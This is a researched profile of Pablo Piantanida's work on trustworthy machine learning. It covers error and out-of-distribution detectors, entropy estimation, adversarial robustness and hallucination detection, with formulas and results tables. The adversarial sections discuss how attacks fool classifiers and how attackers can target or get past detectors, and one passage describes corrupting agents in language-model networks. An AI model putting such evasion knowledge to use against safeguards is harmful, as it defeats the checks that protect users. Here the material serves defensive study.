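# Pablo Piantanida's work on trustworthy AI: detecting errors, unfamiliar inputs, hallucinations and privacy leaks

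## His path from information theory to AI safety

Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist who works on the reliability of machine learning. He is a professor at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school within Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) in Montreal. He is also an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Information theory is the mathematics of how much one variable reveals about another. With students and colleagues, Piantanida has used its methods to study whether people can tell from the outputs of image classifiers and text generators when to trust them. He has also used related tools to study how models leak their training data.

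According to his personal web page, *Pablo Piantanida*, Piantanida took his first degrees at the University of Buenos Aires in 2003 and a doctorate at Université Paris-Sud in Orsay in 2007. That October he joined Supélec, now part of CentraleSupélec. His post was in network information theory, which deals with several senders and receivers sharing limited channels, according to CentraleSupélec's *Juan-Pablo Piantanida*. He spent 2018–19 as a visiting researcher at Mila and the following year at the mathematics laboratory in Orsay.

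Piantanida moved towards deep learning in these years. A European fellowship project called STRUDEL paid for part of this work. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, STRUDEL aimed to use information theory to explain how neural networks learn representations, the internal codes into which they turn their inputs. Piantanida is an author of every paper on the project's publication list.

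ILLS followed in 2022. The French registry of research units lists him as its director from 1 January of that year (RNSR, *ILLS International Laboratory on Learning Systems*), and McGill University (2022) announced the laboratory on 26 April. Its six partners are McGill, the engineering school ÉTS, Mila, Université Paris-Saclay, CentraleSupélec and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. According to CNRS (2022), the laboratory aims to produce mathematical tools that improve learning algorithms and make their use more secure. Its five themes include robust autonomous systems and language processing (McGill Reporter, *International lab dedicated to artificial intelligence kicks off in Montreal*). An early project, with six supervisors, three doctoral students and a postdoctoral fellow, had three narrower goals, according to Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that supports research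 exchanges: detecting errors in image segmentation (the labelling of an image region by region), learning more from less data, and measuring how much information trained software leaks.

Students and junior colleagues do much of this research. The December 2026 version of Pablo Piantanida's Mila profile page lists four doctoral students, two master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. On many of the papers Piantanida is listed last, the usual place for a senior author, and the people listed first did most to shape the method.

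### Deciding with too few bits

Before 2018 Piantanida worked largely on communication problems, among them decisions that several people must reach from partial data. The starting point is the classical hypothesis test. A statistician sees n independent observations and knows that they came from one of two distributions, P₀ or P₁. Declaring P₁ when P₀ is true is a Type I error; declaring P₀ when P₁ is true is a Type II error. She can always get rid of one kind by making more of the other, so the useful quantity is how small the Type II error can become while the Type I error stays under a fixed limit. Stein's lemma gives the answer for large n. The Type II error probability shrinks roughly like 2^(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

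D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log₂ [P₀(x) / P₁(x)].

If P₀ is a fair coin and P₁ is one that lands heads 90% of the time, D is about 0.74 bits. In the long run, each further toss then multiplies the Type II error by about 0.6.

In *Collaborative Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Katz, Piantanida and Debbah (2016) considered two statisticians, one who sees only X and one who sees only Y. Together they must decide which of two joint distributions the pairs follow, exchanging at most R bits per observation. The problem is hardest when X has the same distribution under both hypotheses and so does Y, because then neither statistician can learn anything about which hypothesis is true without the other.

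In their scheme, the statistician with X searches a shared codebook for an entry that fits her data as expected under P₀, and sends its index. If she finds none, she declares P₁. Her colleague checks the entry against his own data and, if it fits, replies with an entry from another codebook, which she checks against her data. They decide on P₀ only if every check succeeds. Katz and colleagues derived an error exponent (the rate at which the Type II error shrinks) that this scheme attains for any two hypotheses. They proved it optimal for one round of exchange in "testing against independence", where X and Y are unrelated under P₁. They also showed that when the number of bits per observation approaches zero, two-way exchange has no asymptotic advantage over a one-way message. The best exponent for general hypotheses remained unknown.

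The other paper from that year is closer still to the later work on trust. Katz, Piantanida and Debbah (2016), in *Distributed Binary Detection with Lossy Data Compression*, considered a receiver who gets a compressed message and must first decide whether the sender is legitimate, and only then reconstruct the sender's data. Both jobs draw on the same budget of bits. Write I(U;Y) for the mutual information between U and Y, the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and let U be the part of the message meant for the test and V the full description. In testing against independence, the required rate is

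I(U;Y) + [I(V;X) − I(V;Y)].

The first term is the error exponent of the test, and the bracket gives the bits needed for an accurate reconstruction. A more reliable check on the sender therefore leaves fewer bits for the content. Katz and colleagues had the receiver attempt a reconstruction only after deciding that the two sources are related, because otherwise the message is probably irrelevant.

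### The same test applied to a classifier

Most of this also applies to a classifier's prediction in place of the suspicious message. A classifier with ten possible labels computes ten scores for each input. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all ten exponentials. This gives the softmax probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability.

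A softmax probability of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the predictions it makes with that probability are correct. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOCTOR* that neural networks tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that a network can choose labels almost as well as the best possible classifier while its probabilities are inaccurate.

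Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data. Given a photograph of a dog, a network trained on handwritten digits still assigns the ten digits probabilities that sum to one, and a single digit may get most of the total. If the network classifies a smudged 4 as a 9, the input is ordinary but the prediction is wrong. Misclassification detection, which means deciding without the true label whether a prediction is wrong, is therefore a separate task from OOD detection, although a low softmax probability for the predicted class can be a warning sign in both.

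A system with a reject option can act on such a warning by withholding its answer. The simplest rule is to reject a prediction whenever the largest softmax probability is below a threshold. The system can again make two kinds of error: rejecting a correct prediction (Type I) and accepting a wrong one (Type II). Raising the threshold reduces Type II errors but increases Type I errors.

Granese and colleagues proved a limit on this trade that holds for every possible detector, and the argument is short. Let P₀ now be the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets right, and P₁ that of inputs it gets wrong. A detector amounts to a region A of inputs on which it rejects. Its Type I error probability is P₀(A) and its Type II error probability is 1 − P₁(A), so the sum is

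P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A) = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest gap |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| over all regions A. The bracket cannot exceed this distance, so the two error probabilities add up to at least one minus the distance. The best detector achieves this minimum by rejecting exactly the inputs that are more likely under P₁ than under P₀.

If the distance is 0.7, a detector that rejects 10 percent of the correct predictions must accept at least 20 percent of the wrong ones. If the distance is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, and a detector can match that minimum by ignoring the input and tossing a coin. The sum weights both error rates equally, but a user may not, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the classifier is right 95 percent of the time, a detector with error rates of 10 and 20 percent rejects a correct answer in 9.5 percent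 of all cases and accepts a wrong one in only 1 percent.

The main difference from the 2016 problems is the number of observations. In those problems, observations from the same source accumulate and the errors decrease exponentially. The user of a classifier usually has a single input and must decide at once, so the errors depend on how much the two distributions overlap. The optimal region can't be computed in practice because P₀ and P₁ are unknown, and Granese and colleagues note that a good classifier makes too few mistakes to provide much data for learning P₁. Practical detectors such as their DOCTOR have to approximate the region from the softmax probabilities, which carry less information than the input.

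### KNIFE, an estimator that can train a network

A theory of neural networks based on entropy and mutual information requires values for both, which are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. In STRUDEL's 2019–20 report, *Information Theory beyond Communications* (CORDIS), the project team explained that unbounded measures cannot feasibly be estimated from finite samples without extra assumptions about the distributions. The team also announced an entropy estimator for use in training. Georg Pichler, Pierre Colombo, Malik Boudiaf (joint first authors) and colleagues presented this estimator, named KNIFE, in *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (2022).

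Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous variable is:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

The usual approach is to fit a density to the data and use it in place of the unknown p when averaging −log p(x) over samples. For training a network, the estimate must also be differentiable, so that gradient descent can act on it, and take little compute. It must also track a distribution that changes at every training step, because the data are the network's own representations.

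Two earlier estimators each fell short. Schraudolph (2004) placed a Gaussian bump on each of a fixed set of samples and learned the widths, but the centres could not follow the data when they moved. McAllester and Stratos (2020) fitted a single Gaussian, which follows easily but cannot represent data in several clusters. KNIFE uses a weighted sum of M Gaussians,

p̂(x) = Σ uₘ N(x; bₘ, Aₘ),

and learns the weights uₘ, the centres bₘ and the full covariance matrices Aₘ. Training consists of lowering the entropy estimate itself. That sounds circular, but the average of −log p̂(x) equals h(X) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density to the fitted one. The divergence is never negative, so pushing the total down closes the gap from above. It is the same thing as fitting the mixture by maximum likelihood.

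KNIFE then estimates mutual information as I(X;Y) = h(X) − h(X|Y). To estimate the conditional entropy h(X|Y), it keeps a separate set of parameters for each value of Y if Y is discrete, or uses a small network to produce the parameters from Y if Y is continuous. Both entropy estimates are too high on average, so their difference can be too high or too low and is not a guaranteed bound on the mutual information.

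Pichler and colleagues first tried it on standard Gaussian data, where the true entropy is known. The errors below are means over 20 runs, with standard deviations.

| Estimator | What training can adjust | Error in 10 dimensions | Error in 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Stratos | centre and widths of one Gaussian | 0.84 ± 1.00 | 3.32 ± 1.83 |
| Schraudolph | widths only | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 9.89 ± 0.16 |
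| KNIFE | weights, centres and full covariances | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 2.80 ± 0.08 |

The single Gaussian did worse, with a large spread between runs, even though its shape exactly matches these data. This suggests that the problem was more in its training than in its form. When Pichler and colleagues reduced the variance step by step, the bias of Schraudolph's method grew, while KNIFE and the single Gaussian adapted to the change. KNIFE also worked on mixtures of triangle-shaped distributions with up to eight dimensions and 256 peaks.

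The tests on real data used the mutual information estimate in a training objective. One test fine-tuned the language model BERT on three tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with a penalty on how much of the input text the representation retains. KNIFE had the best scores on all three. On textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), it scored 72.3 percent, compared with 70.9 for the next best method and 69.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

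Another was fair classification of tweets. The network had to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet was conversational, while its representation revealed as little as possible about the author's race. Pichler and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to recover race from the finished representation. With KNIFE, this classifier did no better than random guessing (50 percent), and there was almost no loss of performance on the main task. On the sentiment task, another estimator, InfoNCE, hid race equally well but lost 10 percent in accuracy, and several others failed to hide it. Pichler and colleagues call this result perfect privacy, but the experiment shows only that one particular classifier could not recover race, and a stronger classifier might be able to.

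The last test was domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled images of one kind and must classify unlabelled images of another. KNIFE averaged 83.4 percent over six pairs of datasets, against 82.8 for the closest competitor, with three runs each and a spread of about half a point. That lead is too small to call a clear win, and another method beat KNIFE by more than a point on two of the six pairs.

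The paper also includes a convergence theorem, but it covers the classical estimator, which uses fixed bumps of equal width w. Pichler and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to KNIFE, so the evidence for KNIFE comes from the experiments. Even for the classical estimator, the theorem requires the number of bumps to grow faster than 1/w^(2d) in d dimensions, which is 10^128 for a width of 0.1 in 64 dimensions.

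Related projects also used mutual information. By 2021, Colombo, Piantanida and Chloé Clavel had already built a mutual information estimator for separating a protected attribute from the rest of a text's representation, according to the publication list in CORDIS's *Information Theory beyond Communications*. Boudiaf and Piantanida worked with Ismail Ben Ayed of ÉTS on few-shot learning, where a model gets only a few labelled examples per class. Their 2020 method maximises the mutual information between the features of the unlabelled examples and the predicted labels. The same group used mutual information to connect two families of training losses in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together.

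### What he means by safety

The STRUDEL report begins its case for safety with self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and domestic robots. The team argued in CORDIS that someone has to formalise which behaviours are desired, unexpected or malicious before anyone can guarantee that such a system behaves correctly. The work planned there includes misclassification detection, few-shot learning and robustness to adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that make a model fail).

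Piantanida takes the same view in an earlier version of his Mila profile page, *Pablo Piantanida*. He describes rigorous techniques for "building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and for establishing confidence in their behaviour, so that society can use them securely. Safety in this sense is a property that a system has or lacks, and the researcher's job is to provide grounds for believing that the system has it.

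By December 2026 the emphasis had moved to the decisions that an AI system makes for itself. In that month's profile, Mila describes him as studying how a system should decide what information to acquire, "which evidence to trust, when to communicate, and when to defer". He also studies when more data, computation or interaction improves a decision enough to be worthwhile, and how to audit AI systems on a limited testing budget. His listed research topics still include AI safety and now include multi-agent systems, but the biography no longer contains the phrase "safe and trustworthy".

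This work resembles his 2016 work in some ways. Deferring is another name for the reject option, and a penalty on interaction serves the same purpose as the limit of R bits did for the two statisticians, but the agents are now language models. In *Corrupting Ties*, a recent paper on his Mila publication list, the researchers replaced the answers of selected agents in a network with biased ones and measured how far the decisions shifted. Decisions shifted most in chains of agents and less in densely connected networks. In a star-shaped network, a corrupted agent at the centre did more damage than one at the edge.

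All of this work concerns whether a given output or source of evidence should be relied on. No statement by Piantanida on AI takeover, forecasts of AI progress or regulation turned up in his profiles, the project reports or a brief search for interviews, and his technical work does not imply a position on any of them.

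## Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs in classifiers, 2021 to 2024

### DOCTOR

The ideal detector of mistakes compares P₀ and P₁, the unknown distributions of the inputs that a classifier gets right and wrong. Granese and colleagues rewrote its rule so that only one unknown quantity remains. Suppose the detector rejects an input x when P₁(x) > γP₀(x), where a lower γ makes it stricter. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting when

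Pe(x) / [1 − Pe(x)] > γ′.

Here Pe(x) is the probability that the prediction for x is wrong, and γ′ is γ times the overall ratio of wrong to correct predictions. The ideal detector therefore puts a threshold on the true error probability. That depends on the true probability of each label for x, but a dataset usually has only one label per image.

DOCTOR estimates Pe(x) from the softmax probabilities pᵢ in one of two ways. The maximum rule uses one minus the largest probability. The sum-of-squares rule uses 1 − Σpᵢ², the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax distribution differ.

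A classifier with five labels might output (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) for one input and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for another. Under the maximum rule, both have a rejection ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Under the sum-of-squares rule, the ratio is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, for the first output, where one other label has all the remaining probability, and 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, for the second, where four labels share it. With a threshold of 1, a detector using the sum-of-squares rule would accept the first prediction and reject the second.

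If the softmax probabilities were the true ones, this distinction would be unwarranted, because both predictions would be wrong 40 percent of the time. The sum-of-squares rule can only do better if the softmax is inaccurate and a scattered output goes with more errors than its maximum suggests. Granese and colleagues did prove a theorem about the rule. Writing S for Σpᵢ², it states that

1 − √S − Δ ≤ Pe(x) ≤ 1 − S + Δ,

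where Δ = 2√(2D) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (in natural logarithms) from the true label probabilities to the softmax. With a perfect softmax, Δ is zero. The theorem then puts the error probability between 0.28 and 0.48 for the output with one rival and between 0.37 and 0.60 for the other, and both ranges contain the true value of 0.4. Once D reaches 0.125, Δ is 1 and the bounds exclude nothing. So the theorem doesn't show that the squares improve on the maximum, and the case for them has to come from experiments.

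The maximum rule ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum-softmax score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. With two labels, the sum-of-squares rule also gives that order, because 1 − S then equals 2m(1 − m), where m is the larger probability.

Granese and colleagues tested DOCTOR on four image datasets and three collections of reviews. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong prediction as more suspect than a random correct one (50 percent is chance). They also measured the false rejection rate, here the share of correct predictions that a detector rejects when it catches 95 percent of the wrong ones. In one setting, the detector could use only the softmax output. In the other, it could also compute gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. In this second setting, they mainly compared DOCTOR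 with ODIN, a 2018 method that thresholds the largest softmax probability after adjusting the input and the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Each cell below gives AUROC and then the false rejection rate, in percent. The DOCTOR results use its sum-of-squares rule.

| Dataset (classifier accuracy) | DOCTOR, softmax only | Maximum softmax | DOCTOR, with gradients | ODIN |
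|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95) | 94.0 / 17.9 | 93.8 / 18.2 | 95.2 / 13.9 | 94.2 / 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (78) | 87.0 / 40.6 | 86.9 / 40.5 | 88.2 / 35.7 | 87.1 / 40.7 |
| TinyImageNet (63) | 84.9 / 45.8 | 84.9 / 45.8 | 86.1 / 43.3 | 84.9 / 45.3 |
| SVHN (96) | 92.3 / 38.6 | 92.3 / 38.6 | 93.0 / 36.6 | 92.3 / 40.7 |
| Amazon Fashion (85) | 89.7 / 27.1 | 87.4 / 50.1 | – | – |
| Amazon Software (73) | 68.8 / 73.2 | 67.3 / 86.6 | – | – |
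| IMDb (90) | 84.4 / 54.2 | 83.7 / 61.7 | – | – |

When they use only the softmax output, DOCTOR and maximum softmax perform almost equally on images. DOCTOR's much larger lead on the reviews is suspect. On Amazon Fashion, DOCTOR's maximum rule had a false rejection rate of 26.3 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for maximum softmax, but the two rank the reviews identically and so should tie. All three scores should also tie on IMDb, because it has only two labels.

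The likely cause is how Granese and colleagues traced the curves, using equally spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest score. When the score is a ratio, confident predictions fall within a tiny part of that range, and widely spaced thresholds can't separate them. In the paper's appendix, the AUROC of the sum-of-squares rule on CIFAR-10 rises from 69.8 to 93.7 as the number of thresholds increases from 10 to 10,000. The maximum rule reaches only 68.5, while maximum softmax, which ranks predictions in the same order, reaches 93.9. The choice of thresholds may also have affected a synthetic two-class test in which DOCTOR scored 78 and maximum softmax 70.

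The results with gradients are more convincing. DOCTOR shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the rejection ratio, then recomputes the ratio. This cut the false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 from 17.9 to 13.9 percent. The maximum rule did about as well with the same kind of shift (13.4 percent), so the improvement comes more from the shift than from the squares. ODIN's shift makes the softmax output more peaked, and its best setting here was no shift at all. Granese and colleagues used one setting per method for all datasets, but they chose it by looking at results on those same datasets, which may make the results look better than they should. Even so, catching 95 percent of the errors on TinyImageNet meant rejecting 43 percent of the correct answers.

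### Learning which confusions signal an error

DOCTOR ignores which labels share the probability. An image classifier that hesitates between cat and dog gets the same score as one that hesitates equally between cat and ship, even if it often mixes up the animals and almost never takes a ship for a cat. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, gave each pair of labels its own weight:

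score(x) = Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

If every pair of different labels has weight 1, this is 1 − Σpᵢ², DOCTOR's sum-of-squares score. Relative Uncertainty learns the weights from held-out images whose labels are known. It looks for weights that make the average score low on correct predictions and high on wrong ones, subject to a limit on their overall size. The solution needs no iterative training. Up to a constant, the weight for labels i and j is

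dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ·E[pᵢpⱼ | wrong] − (1 − λ)·E[pᵢpⱼ | correct]),

where E is an average and λ sets the balance between the two groups. Suppose the product of the cat and dog probabilities averages 0.08 over wrong predictions and 0.01 over correct ones. With λ = 0.5 the weight is 0.035. A pair that is equally common in both groups gets weight zero. On CIFAR-10, the learned weights were indeed high for cats and dogs, which the network often confused.

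Unlike DOCTOR, the score requires labelled mistakes. Dadalto and colleagues say it needs hundreds to a few thousand labelled examples. They also trained a small neural network as a detector on the same held-out data, and it did much worse, so the score's simple form seems to help when mistakes are scarce.

Their main measure was the share of wrong predictions that a detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of the correct ones. DOCTOR's false rejection rate instead measures the share of correct predictions that are rejected, so the numbers in the two papers are not comparable. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions accepted for networks with ordinary training, first with default settings and then with the temperature and pixel shift tuned. ODIN is the tuned version of maximum softmax.

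| Network and dataset | Maximum softmax | DOCTOR | Relative Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 → 24.5 | 31.1 → 21.5 | 32.7 → 18.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 41.5 | 45.7 → 41.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 → 19.4 | 24.3 → 14.3 | 26.2 → 14.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 → 38.3 | 40.0 → 34.9 | 40.6 → 32.7 |

With default settings the three methods are close, and Relative Uncertainty is slightly behind DOCTOR throughout, gaining an advantage only with tuning. DOCTOR beats maximum softmax with the same tuning, though by just 0.2 points on one of the four rows. The methods had similar AUROCs, so the gains are mostly at this one strict operating point.

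Relative Uncertainty was the outright best method in 11 of 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. But it did much worse than DOCTOR on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet trained using mixup, which blends pairs of training images. It missed 37.6 percent of the errors there, while DOCTOR missed 24.5 percent.

The strongest evidence for learned weights comes from a test on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. The ResNet-50 network in that test was so poorly calibrated that its confidence and accuracy differed by about 41 percentage points on average. DOCTOR missed 76.0 percent of the errors and Relative Uncertainty missed 51.7 percent. After a standard temperature correction, which adjusts a single number, the figures were 55.4 and 53.0 percent, so most of the gap came from poor calibration. A later paper, *Beyond the Norms*, extends error detection to regression, where a model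 predicts a quantity instead of a label.

### Unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution input has no correct label to compare with, so a detector has to judge how far it is from what the network knows. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, measured this with the Fisher–Rao distance, which comes from information geometry, the study of probability distributions as points on a curved surface. For two softmax outputs p and q it is

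d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The square roots place each output on a sphere, and the distance between two outputs is the length of the arc between them. It is 0 for identical outputs and π for outputs that share no label.

Igeood computes a typical output for each class from the training data, adds up the distances from a new output to all of them, and treats a low total as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are ten classes and each typical output puts all its probability on its own class. A new output that puts all its probability on one class is at distance 0 from that class's typical output and π from each of the other nine, for a total of 28.3. An output that spreads its probability evenly has a total of 25.0.

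With access to the network's outputs alone, Igeood did only slightly better than an existing score based on the network's "energy". At a threshold that kept 95 percent of the familiar images, Igeood detected 51.6 percent of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51.1 percent for the energy score and 44.9 percent for maximum softmax.

Gomes and colleagues also applied the distance to the network's hidden layers, where they modelled each class as a Gaussian distribution. This version of Igeood caught 92.9 percent of unfamiliar images, against 81.1 percent for the Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how many standard deviations a point lies from a class average. But both methods had used 1,000 sample images from each unfamiliar dataset they were tested on, and Igeood also estimated the averages and spreads of those images. In practice, nobody knows beforehand what the unfamiliar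 images will look like. When tuned on artificially disturbed training images instead, Igeood caught 79.5 percent and the Mahalanobis distance 77.0 percent, and each did better on three of the six combinations of network and dataset.

By 2024 there were many such scores, each of which missed different cases. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) merged 14 of them, including DOCTOR and Igeood. (Dadalto is the Gomes of the Igeood paper.) The scores have different scales, so the method first turns each into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that the detector scores as at least as suspicious as the input. It then adds up −2 ln(p) over the detectors, a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling separate tests. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total and one of 0.01 adds 9.2, so a single detector with a very low p-value can raise the total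 considerably. Fisher's formula assumes independent tests, which these are not, so the method also corrects the threshold, without changing the ranking.

Dadalto and colleagues compared the detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and eight unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the average AUROC and the result on the dataset whose categories are closest to ImageNet's.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Closest categories |
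|---|---|---|
| Merged detector (Fisher) | 89.8 | 75.8 |
| MaxCos, the best single score on average | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Igeood | 84.7 | 71.4 |
| DOCTOR | 84.2 | 75.9 |
| Maximum softmax | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6 | 55.3 |

The merged detector had the best average and was never far behind on any dataset. Much of this comes from merging itself, since simply standardising and averaging the 14 scores gave 89.3. A set of four detectors picked with hindsight reached 91.4, but the best set depended on the dataset.

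The same method can monitor a stream of images for data shift, a change in the kind of input that a deployed model receives. It compares the scores in a window of recent images with those of 1,000 reference images. A window of eight images was enough to distinguish entirely unfamiliar images from normal ones. In another test, the images became steadily more corrupted, and the moving average of the merged score had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's accuracy, which was not available to the detector. DOCTOR and maximum softmax, each used alone, also reached 0.96.

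Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. A score based on the softmax measures uncertainty, but a classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary input, such as a smudged 4, or certain about a strange one. A score based on hidden layers measures distance from the training data, but an odd photograph of a familiar animal may be further away than a clear photograph of a new species. Li and colleagues argue that these mismatches cause errors that no choice of threshold can remove. They found that combining outputs with hidden features, using larger models and datasets, or training on sample outliers did not solve the problem, and that generative models also have basic limits.

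This argument applies directly to Igeood and to the merged detector, because pooling 14 scores can't correct a mistake they all share. The low scores on the categories closest to ImageNet's are consistent with it. The argument is weaker against DOCTOR and Relative Uncertainty when they are used to detect wrong predictions, because uncertainty is much closer to what they need to measure. It also matters less for monitoring a stream, where noticing falling accuracy is more important than identifying the origin of each image.

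Piantanida co-authored all the comparisons in these tables, so none is an independent test of his group's methods. Dadalto and colleagues cite an outside benchmark by Zhang and colleagues from 2023 that found no clear winner in OOD detection. The scores show what worked on the image classifiers of 2021 to 2024 and shouldn't be read as a current ranking.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversary can look for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so a defence has to hold in the worst case as well as on average. One option is to make the classifier itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the small change to each training image that does the most harm and teaches the network to withstand it. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, used the distance that later appeared in Igeood for this purpose. Their method,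 FIRE, minimises

−log p(correct label) + λ·d²,

where d is the Fisher–Rao distance between the softmax outputs for the original and the altered image. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises outputs that move when the image barely changes. If λ is too large, the network gives nearly the same output for everything.

An earlier method, TRADES, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of d². For close outputs, the divergence is about half of d², so the two penalties differ much only when an alteration changes the output a lot. Compared with TRADES on CIFAR-10, FIRE raised accuracy under a standard battery of attacks from 50.5 to 51.5 percent, while accuracy on clean images stayed almost unchanged at 86 percent. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.4 points on clean images and half a point under attack. Training took 11 hours instead of almost 14. These gains are modest, and the attacks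 still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 34 points.

The other option is to detect altered inputs and discard them. Picot, Granese and colleagues (2023), in *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*, did this with data depth, which measures how central a point is in a cloud of data. The oldest version is the halfspace depth that John Tukey introduced in 1975. As *Distributionally Robust Halfspace Depth* (2021) defines it, the depth of a point z is

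D(z) = min over directions u of P(⟨u, X − z⟩ ≥ 0).

In two dimensions, the halfspace depth of a point z is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any line through z. Depth falls from about one half in the middle of a symmetric cloud of data to zero outside it. Finding this minimum takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so halfspace-mass depth instead averages the share of data over random halfspaces that contain the point.

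The detector, HAMPER, treats a low depth as a sign of tampering. The Mahalanobis distance requires estimating and inverting a covariance matrix, which is difficult in high dimensions. Halfspace-mass depth avoids this step, as *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) notes in applying the same depth to text. In the supervised setting, where the detector learns from examples of attacks, HAMPER improved AUROC over the best earlier detector by 13.1 points on SVHN, 14.6 on CIFAR-10 and 22.6 on CIFAR-100.

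Those gains are much larger than FIRE's, but attackers can also target the detector itself. In the FIRE paper, Picot and colleagues warned that sophisticated attacks can generally get past detection. The HAMPER paper argues that halfspace-mass depth is harder to attack with gradients because it is not differentiable, but some attacks don't need gradients.

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) considers an adversary who can use several kinds of attack against the same classifier. Detectors that work well against one kind may do poorly against such a mixture. The paper derives the combination of existing detectors that minimises the largest risk over the possible attacks, so the defender need not know which attack is coming. In experiments, the combination consistently improved on its component detectors and in many cases beat the best existing method. The paper also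 argues that fooling several overlapping detectors at once would be too demanding for an attacker, but the minimax result does not prove this.

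## Detecting unfamiliar text and hallucinations, 2022 to 2026

### Unfamiliar text

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes a sentence through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own representation of the sentence. Detectors of unfamiliar text often measured the Mahalanobis distance from the last layer's representation to the training data. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Piantanida and colleagues combined the representations from all the layers of a text classifier and replaced the Mahalanobis distance with data depth, which HAMPER later used on images. The NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted the paper in 2022, according to Dreyfus-Schmidt's *Out-of-distribution detection in the age of transformers* (2023).

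Text generators are harder to monitor than classifiers. At each step, a generator computes a softmax probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), choosing among roughly a hundred times as many options as a typical classifier. Each choice also affects the later ones. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, unfamiliar input may therefore cause even more problems for generators than for classifiers.

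Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, built a detector that needs only these probabilities, because companies often offer a model through an interface that hides its layers. Let pₜ be the distribution at step t, u the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and T the number of tokens in the output. The simpler version of RAINPROOF computes

score(x) = (1/T) Σₜ D(pₜ‖u)

and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. D is either the Fisher–Rao distance or a Rényi divergence, which belongs to a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence and has a setting for how much unlikely tokens count.

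A distribution far from uniform puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the rule, taken literally, rejects inputs for which the next token is unusually predictable. Darrin and colleagues, however, describe the score as the generator's average uncertainty, which would be the reverse. One of their examples suggests how predictability could be a bad sign. A Spanish-to-English model given a Catalan sentence copied it unchanged, and when a model is copying, the next token is highly predictable.

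The other version of RAINPROOF compares the output with familiar reference texts. It averages the distributions over the whole output, does the same for each reference text, and uses the divergence from the closest match as its score.

Darrin and colleagues gave translation models text in unfamiliar languages (such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish) and on unfamiliar subjects (such as medicine), and gave a customer-service chatbot other kinds of conversation. The table shows AUROC in percent. The RAINPROOF results use the Rényi divergence.

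| Detector | Languages | Subjects | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAINPROOF, no reference texts | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| RAINPROOF, with reference texts | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| Mahalanobis | 92 | 78 | 84 |
| Energy | 89 | 79 | 65 |
| Maximum softmax | 87 | 79 | 66 |

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs only helps if the model handles them badly. The model did much worse on unfamiliar languages, where its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, was 18.3, compared with 60.5 on familiar inputs. It did only slightly worse on unfamiliar subjects, averaging 43.3 compared with 46.9 on familiar inputs.

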